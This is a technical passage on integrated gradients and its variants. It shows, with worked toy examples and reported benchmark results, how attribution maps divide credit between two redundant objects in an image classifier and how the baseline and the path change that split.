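The minimum, min(a, b), gives the opposite result. It describes a network that requires both objects, and IG gives all the credit to the weaker one. For min(x₁, x₂) with an input of (1, 3), Sundararajan and colleagues calculate a score of 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. They call x₁ the critical variable, because the output would rise only if x₁ did. So we can't tell from a map that marks one object whether that object was enough by itself or was the weaker of two required objects.

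A trained network may well prefer the stronger object without ignoring the weaker one completely. We can model this with a softened maximum:

F(a, b) = (1/k) × ln((exp(ka) + exp(kb))/2)

The constant k sets how sharply the function selects the stronger object. For very small k, F is close to the average of a and b, and for very large k it is close to the maximum. The slope with respect to a is σ(k(a − b)), and the slope with respect to b is 1 minus that. Near the baseline both objects are faint and the difference between them is tiny, so both slopes are close to ½ and B gains almost as much as A. Further along the path the difference grows, and A takes more and more of the rise. Integrating gives

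IG_A = a × m and IG_B = b × (1 − m), with m = ln((1 + exp(k(a − b)))/2) / (k(a − b))

| k | IG: A | IG: B | A's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.439 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.620 | 0.342 | 64% |
| 100 | 0.931 | 0.062 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.006 | 99% |
| Maximum | 1 | 0 | 100% |

The scores in the table are for a = 1 and b = 0.9. Since m depends only on k(a − b), a difference of 0.01 at k = 100 has the same effect on m as a difference of 0.1 at k = 10. For large k, B's score falls slowly, roughly as 1/k. At k = 100, IG still gives B a score of 0.062, whereas covering B lowers the output by less than a millionth.

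Lundstrom and colleagues prove that for networks with ReLU or maximum operations, there may be no upper limit on the ratio of the change in an IG score to the change in the input. If the gradient changes smoothly, there is a limit. For the softened maximum with evidence between 0 and 1, their formula gives a limit of 1 + k/4, which is 26 at k = 100. The actual ratio near a tie is about half that. If a = b = 1 and k = 100, both objects score 0.5, and lowering b to 0.99 changes the scores to 0.620 and 0.376.

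Networks can also combine evidence in several ways at once. IG is linear in the function, so the scores for an average of two functions are the averages of their scores. If the output were the average of the capped sum and the maximum, objects with evidence of 1 and 0.9 would score 0.763 and 0.237. The weaker object would still be visible on the map, but it would look much weaker than it is.

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, use a related function, max(x₁, x₂ − 1), to criticise the straight path. The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (3, 3). On the path both inputs equal 3α, and 3α is greater than 3α − 1, so the output never depends on x₂. IG gives 3 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, even though their values are equal, because subtracting 1 makes the function asymmetric. Subtracting 0.001 instead would give the same scores.

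Zhuo and Ge find the zero for x₂ counterintuitive, and they get a non-zero score by changing both the path and the baseline. Their objection has some force, since x₂ alone would produce an output of 2. Occlusion does not help, because it gives 1 to x₁ and, again, 0 to x₂. But the zero correctly describes the straight path. It is a fault only if we want to know what could have produced the output without x₁, rather than what determined the output along this path.

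### Exact ties and max pooling

If a = b, the straight path for max(a, b) runs along the kink where the function switches from one object to the other. Raising a slightly raises the output at a slope of 1, but lowering a slightly does not change the output because b is still there, so the partial derivative does not exist. Lerma and Lucas point out that this is true at every point of the line a = b, so IG is undefined for a tie. This happens even though the function has a gradient almost everywhere in the plane, because the whole path lies on that line.

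Software returns an answer anyway, because it assigns some slope to each kink. Common packages set the slope of ReLU at zero to 0. If we write the maximum as b + ReLU(a − b), the slope at a tie is therefore 0 for a and 1 for b, and B gets all the credit. If we write the same function as a + ReLU(b − a), A gets all the credit. A third version, (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2, gives each object half if the software sets the slope of the absolute value at zero to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to always give identical scores to networks with identical outputs, but at an exact tie this guarantee fails in practice.

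Smoothing the kink gives an even split when the objects tie. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn replace every ReLU in a network with a smooth curve, the softplus ln(1 + exp(kz))/k. This turns b + ReLU(a − b) into the softened maximum from above, apart from a constant that does not affect the gradients. They prove that the scores of the smoothed network approach those of the original as k grows, provided that the path has almost no points on a kink. For a = 1 and b = 0.9, the scores approach 1 and 0. A tie does not meet this condition, but the softened maximum is symmetric, so each object gets exactly half the credit for every k. An even split is therefore the natural convention for ties, although software need not follow it.

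Exact ties between objects must be rare in photographs, because the responses would have to agree to the last digit. Near-ties are more common, and there the lead can change along the path. If it changes at the right moment, even a strict maximum can produce a map that marks both objects equally. Suppose that A has slightly more evidence than B until the output reaches half its final value, and B has slightly more from then on. Integrated gradients credits each object with the rise in output while that object leads, so each gets half.

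Max pooling layers in image classifiers produce patterns in attribution maps. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele computed gradient maps at the final convolutional layer of VGG11, an 11-layer image classifier, and found a checkerboard pattern. They explain that the max pooling layer after this convolutional layer passes all of the gradient to the strongest response in each window.

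Max pooling does not generally force a choice between two dogs. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last pooling layer of such a network compares responses within 2 × 2 windows on a 14 × 14 grid, whose neighbouring positions are 16 pixels apart in the photograph. The strongest responses to two dogs 100 pixels apart will therefore fall into different windows, and both can pass through. The layer mainly selects between neighbouring parts of the same dog, though each response at this depth depends on a wide area of the picture. A pooling layer that kept only the largest response in the whole picture would make the responses to the two dogs compete directly.

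ResNet-18, the other classifier that Rao and colleagues tested, instead averages over the whole picture at the end. They note that all responses in the layer before the average receive an equal share of the gradient. An average is a sum divided by a constant, so both dogs contribute to the logit and neither blocks the other at that step. One dog can still lose its credit if the output levels off before the network detects that dog.

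### When the network detects one object first

So far, the evidence for both objects has grown at the same rate along the path. In a network with many layers, the evidence for a dog may instead stay at zero while the picture is dark, rise quickly once the dog's shape is recognisable, and then level off. If the evidence for one dog rises earlier than the evidence for the other, IG can give the first dog all the credit, even under the capped sum.

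Suppose the evidence from A rises evenly from 0 to 1 between 10 and 30 percent of the path, and the evidence from B does the same between 40 and 60 percent. At 30 percent, A alone has brought the capped sum to its ceiling of 1, so the output doesn't change when the evidence from B rises. Integrated gradients therefore gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, although each object is enough alone and both supply the same evidence in the finished photograph. Occlusion would give both a score of 0.

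If the two periods overlap, the objects share part of the rise. Suppose B's evidence instead rises between 20 and 40 percent of the path. At 20 percent, A alone has raised the output to 0.5. Both kinds of evidence then grow at the same rate, each adding 0.25 before the total reaches 1 at 25 percent of the path. The scores are therefore 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. In general, if d is B's delay divided by the length of the rise, A scores (1 + d)/2 and B scores (1 − d)/2, so A gets all the credit when d = 1.

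| B's evidence rises between | IG: A | IG: B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12% and 32% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 20% and 40% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 30% and 50%, or later | 1 | 0 |

So a small delay has a small effect, unlike a small difference in evidence under the maximum. If the delay is long enough, stronger evidence cannot make up for it. If the evidence from B rose to 3 between 40 and 60 percent, B would still score 0, whereas the proportional rule would give it 0.75.

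Uneven lighting could cause such a delay. As the photograph brightens along the path, a hidden unit may respond only once the contrast in its part of the picture passes a threshold. Suppose the evidence from A rises between 10 and 30 percent of the path. If B is an identical dog in the shade, with half the contrast, the photograph must be twice as bright for B to reach the same contrast, so its evidence rises between 20 and 60 percent. Under the capped sum, A then scores 0.833 and B scores 0.167, even though the network has fully detected both dogs in the finished photograph (a = b = 1).

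This example is consistent with the symmetry theorem because the shaded dog has different pixel values. It is also consistent with the proportional rule because, although the output is a function of a + b, the ratio of a(α) to b(α) changes along the path. If that ratio stays constant, the shares are proportional to the evidence, even if both kinds of evidence grow in sudden jumps.

The detection order matters only because the output levels off. If the output were a + b, each object's score would equal its own final evidence, whatever the order. A sigmoid output, σ(a + b), is enough to make the order matter. Suppose A's evidence rises from 0 to 5 first, and B's then does the same. A gains σ(5) − σ(0) = 0.493 and B gains σ(10) − σ(5) = 0.0066, so A's score is about 74 times B's even though the two dogs have equal evidence. B's score is the same as its occlusion score, because A is already fully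 present when B's evidence begins to rise.

When the output is the maximum of the evidence for each object, IG can give the weaker object most of the credit if it is detected first. Suppose the evidence for dog A reaches its full value of 1 early, and the evidence for dog B later rises to 1.2. B contributes nothing until it overtakes A, so IG gives 1 to A and 0.2 to B. Occlusion gives 0 to A and 0.2 to B, because B alone determines the final output. The IG map would therefore mark mainly A, while the occlusion map would mark only B.

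An object can also lose credit it has gained. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a hidden neuron's activity can rise and then fall along the path. Suppose that as the picture gets brighter, A's evidence rises to 1 and falls back to 0.4, and then B's evidence rises to 1. Under the capped sum, the output rises to 1, falls to 0.4 and rises to 1 again, so A ends with 0.4 of the credit and B with 0.6.

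The credit available to an object detected late on the path depends on where the output levels off. In the Inception experiment by Sundararajan and colleagues, most probabilities had leveled off by about a fifth of the way along the path. If the network detects a second dog only after that point, little of the rise is left to divide between the two dogs.

Lundstrom and colleagues found an example that fits these mechanisms in ResNet-152, a much deeper trained image classifier. It classified a photograph of two traffic lights with a confidence of 0.981, and most of the IG scores were on or around the right-hand light. They then ranked the neurons of one convolutional layer by how much each contributed to the scores on that light, and switched off the top 1 percent. The confidence rose to 0.996, and the IG scores moved to the left-hand light. When they instead ranked the neurons by their contribution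 over the whole picture and switched off the top 1 percent, the confidence fell to 0.939 and the scores scattered over a broad area.

The move away from the right light is unsurprising because the researchers chose the neurons for their part in marking it. The high confidence is more informative because it suggests that the left light could support the classification almost alone, although the original map had concentrated on the right one. But this is a single photograph, and switching off neurons creates a slightly different network. The experiment also did not track the evidence from each light along the path, so the original map could reflect a maximum, a difference in detection order or much stronger evidence from the right light.

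Dimming the marked object slightly would help tell the first two apart. Under a maximum with evidence of 1 for A and 0.9 for B, dimming A by 20 percent lowers its evidence to about 0.8, and all the credit moves to B. If A instead has all the credit because its evidence rises early, between 10 and 30 percent of the path, the same dimming shifts that rise to between 12.5 and 37.5 percent. B's evidence doesn't begin to rise until 40 percent, so A keeps all the credit.

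## How do the baseline and the path decide which object gets the credit?

The calculations so far used a single path, which brightens the whole photograph evenly from black. A different baseline or path gives different scores for the same network. Researchers have proposed many alternatives, mostly to make the maps cleaner, but some also change how two objects share the credit.

### Dark objects on a black baseline

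Every IG score is multiplied by xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the pixel's change from the baseline, so a black pixel on a black baseline scores exactly 0, however strongly the output depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar and the baseline are both 0, blood sugar gets no credit for the model's prediction of high risk. In the paper's maps for Inception-v4, the black parts of a killer whale received little credit, and the green background behind a goldfinch received a lot.

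By completeness, the credit that a dark object doesn't receive must go to other pixels. Suppose a black dog stands in snow, and the network's evidence is the difference in brightness between the snow and the dog. On the path from a black baseline, the dog stays at 0 while the snow brightens, so the snow gets all the credit. The dog gets all of it if the baseline is white, because the snow then stays at 1 while the dog darkens. *XRAI* (Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar case with a photograph of a black beetle, where IG with a black baseline credited bright background pixels instead of the centre of the beetle.

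Another example has a black dog and a white dog on a mid-grey background, with brightness running from 0 to 1. The evidence from each dog is twice the absolute difference between its brightness and the background's, so each dog supplies evidence of 1. The output is the capped sum of the evidence. The scores depend on the baseline as follows.

| Baseline | Black dog | Background around it | White dog | Background around it |
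|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| White | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mid-grey | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the black and white maps | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blurred | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The scores in every row sum to 1. On every path the evidence from the two dogs grows at the same rate, so the differences in score come entirely from the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline the map marks only the white dog, and with a white baseline it marks only the black one.

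The mid-grey baseline works well here because neither dog is grey, but it would hide a grey dog. Researchers sometimes use this baseline without meaning to. Miglani and colleagues used a baseline of zeros, which appears grey in their pictures because the software had already shifted the pixel values so that zero was mid-range.

Kapishnikov and colleagues combine a black and a white baseline. They argue that this gives every pixel an equal chance of receiving credit, because its distances from black and from white always sum to 1. But the pixel's value rises on the path from black and falls on the path from white. A mid-grey pixel changes by +0.5 on the first path and −0.5 on the second, so its scores cancel if its gradient is the same on both. This is why the background scores 0 in the table even though it supplies half of each contrast. A grey dog could disappear from the map in the same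 way, although in a real network the gradients on the two paths usually differ, so the scores cancel only partially.

### Blurred, noisy and photographic baselines

In the blurred row of the table, each dog and its surroundings merge into a shade halfway between the two. The black and white dogs then receive equal scores, since blurring works the same way on light and dark areas. But Sturmfels and colleagues point out that a pixel that resembles its neighbours hardly changes under blurring and so gets little credit. A dog with a spotted coat may then score higher than a plain one. If the blur is too weak to hide a large dog, the network may already recognise that dog at the baseline, which leaves less credit to distribute.

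A "maximum distance" baseline gives each pixel the value farthest from its own. A black dog becomes a white silhouette and a white dog a black one, so neither gets zero attribution for matching the baseline. But this baseline still contains much of the original picture. If the network recognises the silhouettes and already gives an output of 0.6, only 0.4 is left to explain.

A baseline of uniform random noise gives each pixel a random brightness. Some pixels of each dog will be close to their baseline values and receive almost no credit, which makes the map speckled. Averaging the maps for many noise images removes the speckles. In the example above, the average would be close to the mid-grey row, since the noise averages to mid-grey over each dog. Black and white pixels differ from the noise by 0.5 on average and mid-grey pixels by only 0.25, so grey objects still tend to get less credit.

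Another baseline is the photograph itself with Gaussian noise added. If the noise is weak, both dogs remain visible at the baseline and the output is near its ceiling along the whole path. The scores then sum to almost zero, the same weakness the plain gradient has. Stronger noise hides the dogs and makes this baseline more like uniform noise.

The remaining option in the comparison by Sturmfels and colleagues is expected gradients, which uses other photographs from the training data as baselines. It computes IG scores for each baseline and averages the scores:

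EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ of IGᵢ(x, x′)

Another option is to compute integrated gradients with many training photographs as baselines and average the scores. Each path is a cross-fade from one training photograph to the photograph under study. Because the starting brightness varies between baselines, neither a dark nor a bright dog consistently loses its credit. This differs from using one average photograph as the baseline, which would be a nearly uniform blur. The averaged scores sum to the output for the photograph under study minus the average output for the baselines.

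### Does a new baseline change the detection order?

One might expect a white baseline to help the network detect a dark dog earlier. For many detectors it makes no difference. On a path from any single colour, the difference between two pixels at fraction α is

α(xᵢ − xⱼ)

which does not depend on the colour. A filter that responds only to differences, such as an edge detector, therefore gives the same response along both paths. If a dog in the shade needs twice as much brightening as a dog in the sun to reach some contrast, this remains true when the path starts from white.

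If filters also respond to overall brightness, changing the baseline from black to white can reverse the order in which the network detects two dogs, because the white baseline may activate a filter at the start of the path that would otherwise stay off until later. Such reversals are even more likely when the baselines are other photographs. If a photograph has dense leaves where dog A will appear and plain sky where dog B will appear, the network could well detect B first, while with a different photograph it could detect A first.

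Averaging over baselines then also averages over the order in which the network detects the dogs. Suppose the output is the capped sum, the network detects A first for 70 of 100 baselines, and the first dog always reaches the ceiling before the evidence for the other begins to rise. One dog gets all the credit on each path, but the average scores are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Averaging helps less when the output is the maximum instead. If A has slightly more evidence than B along most of every path, B will still get very little credit.

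### Which baseline works best?

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels first and measuring how far the logit fell. Uniform noise and training photographs did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline scores better when it resembles the test's method of removing pixels.

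In another test, they covered a square around the centre of mass of each map. All baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random scores, possibly because the main object is usually near the middle of the photograph. The test would work poorly for two dogs, because the centre of mass of a map that marks both lies between them.

The best baseline also depends on the task. *Guided Integrated Gradients* compares baselines by the AUC, which measures how well the map separates pixels inside a human annotation from those outside. The AUC is the probability that a random pixel inside scores higher than a random pixel outside, so a random map gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For IG on ImageNet photographs and an Inception network, the AUC was 0.655 with a black baseline, 0.667 with black and white, and 0.689 with two random baselines. For photographs of the retina, the order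 was reversed, and the same baselines gave 0.833, 0.824 and 0.791.

Retinal photographs can show both pale deposits and dark haemorrhages from diabetic eye disease, and both count towards the same class. With a black baseline, the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is smaller for the haemorrhages. The comparison pools all annotated lesions, so the high value for the black baseline does not rule out a bias towards the pale ones.

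### XRAI and the two goldfinches

XRAI uses the black and white baselines, but adds up the scores over regions instead of displaying them pixel by pixel. It works in three stages:

- An algorithm divides the photograph into regions of similar colour. It does this six times at different scales, so the regions overlap.
- IG gives every pixel a score, with both black and white baselines.
- Starting from an empty mask, XRAI repeatedly adds the region with the highest total score per unit of area, until the mask covers the photograph.

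The map ranks regions by the order in which they joined the mask. A viewer can then choose to see, for example, the top 3 or 10 percent of the picture.

In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues, a mask covering 3 percent of the image shows one of two goldfinches, and a mask covering 10 percent shows both. The smaller mask can show only one bird even when IG divides the credit almost equally. Suppose that each bird covers 5 percent of the photograph and that their IG scores are 0.526 and 0.474, spread evenly over each bird. Every region of the first bird then ranks above every region of the second, so a 5 percent mask contains only the first bird and a 10 percent mask contains both. The ranking would be the same if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1.

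The scores are uneven within each bird, and XRAI builds each bird from many regions. If the two birds had nearly equal scores, parts of both would probably appear early. The order in the figure therefore suggests that some regions of the first bird scored higher, but it doesn't show by how much. In another figure, which shows two Norfolk terriers, the mask at 20 percent contains both dogs.

Summing scores over regions makes them more stable. Kapishnikov and colleagues tested IG on artificial functions of two pixels, each with a sharp peak at the input and random values elsewhere. A small change in either pixel lowered the output sharply, yet IG sometimes gave one of them a score of 0 because of the function's shape far from the peak. The two scores still summed to 1, so adding them removes the problem if both pixels belong to the same bird, but if they belong to different birds, one bird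 still scores 0.

On annotated ImageNet photographs, XRAI reached an AUC of 0.836, compared with 0.729 for the same IG scores without regions. Some of this gain probably comes from filling in whole regions, since the annotations also cover whole objects. On retinal photographs, where the lesions are small, *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020) reports a slightly lower AUC for XRAI (0.805) than for IG with the same two baselines (0.818).

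### Cutting off the flat stretch

The other way to change the scores is to change the path, or how much each part of it counts. Miglani and colleagues developed Split IG to remove the noise that gathers after the output has levelled off. It finds the first point α* at which the output has made 90 percent of its total rise, and adds up gradients only until then:

Split IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀^α* ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

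Split IG keeps only part of the path, and the scores from that part sum to 90 percent of the change in output. For Inception-v3, the map from the full path resembled the map from the discarded part (cosine similarity 0.88) more than the map from the kept part (0.63). A cosine similarity of 1 means that two maps differ only in overall strength.

Miglani and colleagues tested the maps by removing pixels in two separate runs, one starting with the highest-scoring pixels and the other with the lowest. A better ranking gives a larger area between the two output curves. For Inception-v3, this area was 0.249 with ordinary IG, 0.284 with Split IG, and 0.157 with only the part that Split IG discards. Small random changes to the photograph also altered the Split IG maps slightly less than the ordinary IG maps.

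Removing the flat stretch does not help an object that the network detects late. In the earlier example, the evidence from A rises between 10 and 30 percent of the path, and the evidence from B rises between 40 and 60 percent. Under the capped sum, the output has completed 90 percent of its rise by α = 0.28. Split IG stops there, so A scores 0.9 and B still scores 0.

When the periods overlap, stopping the path early reduces the later object's share of the credit. If the evidence from B rises between 20 and 40 percent of the path, Split IG stops at α = 0.24 and gives A 78 percent of the credit and B 22 percent, instead of 75 and 25.

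The flat stretch may contain changes that should count. Suppose A's evidence rises to 0.9, then falls to 0.3 while B's rises from 0 to 0.6 at the same rate. The total stays at 0.9 during this exchange, so the output is flat, but IG moves 0.6 of the credit from A to B. The final credit, 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, matches their evidence in the finished photograph. Split IG stops before the exchange and gives all the credit to A. The large gradients that Miglani and colleagues found on the flat stretch could include exchanges like this one, although the poor ranking by the discarded part suggests that much of that part was noise.

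### Weighting the path by the slope of the output

Integrated Decision Gradients, or IDG, replaces the sharp cut with a continuous weight. Walker and colleagues multiply the gradient at each point by the slope of the output along the path:

IDGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ × dF/dα dα

The gradients get no weight where the output is flat, because dF/dα is zero there, and more weight where the output rises steeply. Because the steep part may be short, the method first measures the output at evenly spaced points and then takes more samples where the output changes most. In one example, 31 of 50 samples lay in the first fifth of the path.

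Walker and colleagues tested IDG on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. The deletion test blackens the highest-scoring pixels first and measures the area under the output curve, where lower is better. For ResNet-101, the area was 0.181 with IG, 0.148 with Split IG and 0.108 with IDG. The insertion test starts with a blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so higher is better. On this test, the three methods scored 0.498, 0.535 and 0.592, respectively.

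They state that IDG satisfies completeness if the output never decreases along the path. This cannot be right in general, because adding up the scores of all pixels gives

Σᵢ IDGᵢ(x) = ∫₀¹ (dF/dα)² dα

In the one-input example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with an input of 2, the slope along the path is 2 in the first half and 0 in the second. The IDG score is therefore 2, although the output rises by only 1. IDG scores can still rank pixels, but they don't measure each pixel's share of the output.

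Of two objects, IDG gives more credit to the one the network detects while the output is rising fastest. Suppose the evidence from A rises from 0 to 0.5 over the first 40 percent of the path, and the evidence from B rises by the same amount over the next 10 percent. Both contribute 0.5 to the capped sum, so IG splits the credit evenly, but IDG gives 20 percent to A and 80 percent to B.

The later object can get more credit when the periods of detection overlap. If A's evidence rises between 10 and 30 percent of the path and B's between 20 and 40 percent, the output rises twice as fast once both are growing, and B's share is 33 percent instead of 25. But if B's evidence begins to rise only after the output has reached its ceiling, B scores 0 again.

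With a smooth ceiling, IDG makes the imbalance much worse than IG does. In the earlier sigmoid example, where A's evidence rises from 0 to 5 before B's does, IG gave A about 74 times as much credit as B. If both rise at the same steady rate, IDG in effect squares the slope, which is already small during B's rise, so the ratio grows to about 3,700.

In one photograph from Walker and colleagues, IDG marks both a tripod in the foreground and another in the background more strongly than Guided IG does. This fits the calculation if the network detects the second tripod while the output is still rising. Ordinary IG may also have credited the second tripod, with noise hiding the credit on the map.

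### Moving the least influential pixels first

Guided IG changes the path. At each step, it moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients, typically the lowest 10 percent, towards their final values, rather than brightening all pixels together. It continues until every pixel reaches its final value. Irrelevant pixels therefore tend to change when their gradients are small, so they accumulate little noise.

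The Guided IG path still runs continuously from the baseline to the photograph, so its scores satisfy completeness. But the path can stray far from the straight line. Dividing that line into segments and running Guided IG within each limits the straying, because the path must then pass through fixed points called anchors.

With two redundant objects, Guided IG can favor the opposite object from IG. In a simple example, each dog is a single pixel that rises from 0 to 1, and the output is the capped sum of their evidence, 1 from A and 0.9 from B. B's pixel has the smaller gradient, 0.9 instead of 1, so Guided IG first moves it to its final value. This raises the output to 0.9, and A can add only the last 0.1. Guided IG therefore scores A at 0.1 and B at 0.9, whereas IG gives them 0.526 and 0.474. If B's evidence were 0.999, B would get 0.999 of the credit, and only an exact tie would split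 it evenly.

Adding a single anchor halfway along the line changes the scores to 0.5 each. Real dogs consist of many pixels with different gradients, so the path would probably move parts of both dogs in turn, and the result would be less extreme. But the method's objective does not favour sharing the credit. The ideal path minimises the sum of the absolute contributions of all pixels, and under the capped sum that total is 1 whether A, B or both get the credit.

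But Guided IG can remove the advantage of early detection. Suppose A's evidence rises as A brightens from 10 to 30 percent, and B's rises as B brightens from 40 to 60 percent. When A reaches 10 percent, its gradient becomes positive while B's is still zero, so the method leaves A there and brightens B to 40 percent. Both gradients are then equal, so the dogs brighten together and each gets half the credit.

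| Method | A's and B's shares if B's evidence rises between 20% and 40% | A's and B's shares if it rises between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 75%, 25% | 100%, 0% |
| Split IG | 78%, 22% | 100%, 0% |
| IDG | 67%, 33% | 100%, 0% |
| Guided IG | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

A small difference between A and B would end Guided IG's even split. If B's evidence rose between 40 and 65 percent, a little more gradually than A's, B would have the smaller gradient and get all the credit, whereas if B's evidence rose between 40 and 55 percent, A would get all of it.

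Under the maximum, the weaker dog has a gradient of zero, so Guided IG brightens it until it becomes the stronger one. The two dogs keep switching places this way, and each causes part of the rise in the output. Their scores depend on the step size because the path stays close to the kink, where the gradient is undefined. Software that uses only the gradient at the start of each step may record zeros for most of the rise.

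*Guided Integrated Gradients* reports that the AUC for an Inception network on ImageNet rose from 0.655 with IG to 0.712 with Guided IG. On retinal photographs, the AUC fell from 0.833 with IG to 0.619 with Guided IG without anchors, but rose to 0.863 with 20 anchors. The paper does not establish why the retinal maps needed anchors. One possible reason is that a retina often has many lesions that support the same diagnosis, and a path without anchors may credit only some of them, as in the capped sum.

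### From blurred to sharp

Blur IG, the method of Xu and colleagues, starts from a completely blurred copy of the photograph and sharpens it in steps. At each step it multiplies a pixel's gradient by the pixel's change during that step. The blurred copy is the baseline, so the user does not have to choose a baseline colour. Xu and colleagues also prefer this path because blurring only removes structure, whereas a path from random noise can create patterns that the photograph does not contain.

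The method also shows how much detail the network needs. The width of the blur, σ, is the standard deviation of the filter that mixes neighbouring pixels. For a photograph of a steel arch bridge, most of the credit came from widths between 6 and 3, where the picture was still coarse. For a Maltese dog that filled its photograph to a similar extent, most came from widths between 3 and 0, presumably because dog breeds differ in fine details.

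For two dogs of the same breed, the detection order on this path depends on their size. A copy at half the size needs half the blur width to look equally sharp. Suppose the evidence from a large dog rises from 0 to 1 as σ falls from 6 to 4, and the evidence from the smaller copy does the same as σ falls from 3 to 2. Under the capped sum, the large dog gets all the credit, even though the original photograph contains equal evidence for both. On a brightness path, the network could detect both dogs at the same time, and IG would share the credit. Blur IG therefore divides credit more fairly between a black dog and a white dog of equal size, but it can leave out a dog because it is small.

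Xu and colleagues illustrate this difference with a photograph of a baboon. IG with a black baseline emphasised the light parts, while Blur IG emphasised the outline of the head and limbs. On 9,684 annotated ImageNet photographs, Blur IG had an AUC of 0.738, compared with 0.710 for IG with a black baseline and 0.836 for XRAI. On 141 retinal photographs, Blur IG had the highest AUC at 0.831, just above IG with a black baseline at 0.828.

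### Walking away from the class

IG², the method of Zhuo and Ge, builds the path backwards from the photograph. It picks a reference photograph of another class and computes the activity of the network's second-to-last layer for both. It then changes the original in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the difference between the two sets of activities, and uses the last image as the baseline. It adds up the gradients of the class output along this path and averages the scores over several references. Both the baseline and the path therefore depend on the photograph and the network.

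This procedure can give credit to the second object even when the network uses only the strongest one. Suppose the layer contains max(a, b), where a = 1 and b = 0.9 are the evidence for objects A and B. At first only a affects the layer, so the steps reduce a. Once a has fallen to 0.9, the steps alternate between reducing b and a, so both objects receive credit. The non-zero score for x₂ in the toy function max(x₁, x₂ − 1) arises in the same way. From the input (3, 3), the path first lowers x₁ to 2, then lowers both inputs down to the baseline (0, 1).

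The outcome is different if the evidence levels off before the second-to-last layer. If that layer contains min(1, a + b) and both objects are fully present, a small change in either dog has no effect on it. The gradient for the dogs is then zero, so the path leaves them unchanged and changes other pixels instead. If the evidence levels off smoothly, the gradients are tiny but not zero. IG² rescales every step to a fixed length, so the path still moves, and small differences between the dogs may decide its direction. If only the final softmax is saturated, the layer can still respond to both dogs, and both can receive credit.

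Using Inception-v3 on annotated ImageNet photographs, Zhuo and Ge measured an AUC of 0.805 for IG², compared with 0.536 for IG, 0.599 for Guided IG and 0.666 for expected gradients. They tested the baseline and the path separately on maps of defects in silicon wafers. With a straight path, replacing the black baseline with the IG² baseline raised the AUC from 0.732 to 0.845. Adding the IG² path raised it only to 0.849, so nearly all of the gain came from the baseline. The path had a larger effect on the insertion test, raising the score from 0.842 to 0.898.

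The choice of reference also affects the map. References from classes to which the network gave a high probability for the photograph produced more concentrated maps that covered less of the object, while references from unrelated classes produced more complete but noisier ones. Zhuo and Ge separated photographs with "interference" objects from those with a plain background. The interfering objects belonged to other classes, such as the player beside a saxophone, so the comparison does not show how IG² treats two saxophones.

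### What the reported gains measured

The averages for all these methods pool photographs with one object and photographs with several, so they can improve even if the maps still leave out the second object. Suppose two dogs of equal size lie inside the annotation, and a map marks one perfectly but gives the other the same scores as the background. The AUC is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is higher than the average of 0.712 for Guided IG with the Inception network.

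A map that marks only one of two equal dogs can score well on an insertion test. If the model's output is the maximum of the two dogs' scores, restoring all of one dog brings back the full output, whereas restoring half of each may bring back only half of it. The same map scores badly on a deletion test, because the output stays high until the second dog is removed too. For photographs with redundant objects, changing a method to mark one object instead of both could therefore improve its score on one test and worsen it on the other.

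## Which methods share the credit, and is sharing right?

Whether a map should mark one dog, both or neither depends on what the viewer wants to know. An attribution score can answer at least four questions about an object:

- Would the output fall without it?
- Is it enough alone?
- What is its fair share of the output?
- How many other things would have to change before it made a difference?

Suppose a photograph contains n ≥ 2 dogs, and the output is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. Removing any one dog doesn't change the output, so each dog scores 0 on that test. Any dog alone produces the full output of 1. Dividing that output equally gives each dog 1/n. A dog makes a difference only after the other n − 1 are removed, and the usual score, 1/(1 + number of other dogs removed), is also 1/n.

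We measure what an object does alone by keeping it and covering everything else. For the same network and the same photograph of two redundant dogs, an occlusion map is black, while a map of each dog's effect alone shows both at full brightness.

### The Shapley value

The standard definition of a fair share is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Starting from the baseline, we add the parts of the input one at a time and record how much each changes the output when it arrives. The Shapley value of a part is its average contribution over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the parts in the set S are present, and there are n parts, then

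φᵢ = Σ_S |S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over all sets S that leave out part i. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With only two objects, the formula becomes

φ_A = ½ × (v(A) − v(∅)) + ½ × (v(A, B) − v(B))

The first bracket is what A adds alone, and the second is its occlusion score. For two equal redundant objects these are 1 and 0, so each object gets ½.

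Suppose the output is the maximum of the evidence for A, which is 1, and the evidence for B, which is 0.9. If A comes first, A adds 1 and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 0.9 and A adds the remaining 0.1. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.55 to A and 0.45 to B, whereas IG gives all the credit to A.

| Function | Evidence (a, b) | IG: A | IG: B | Shapley: A | Shapley: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
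| Capped sum | 1, 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
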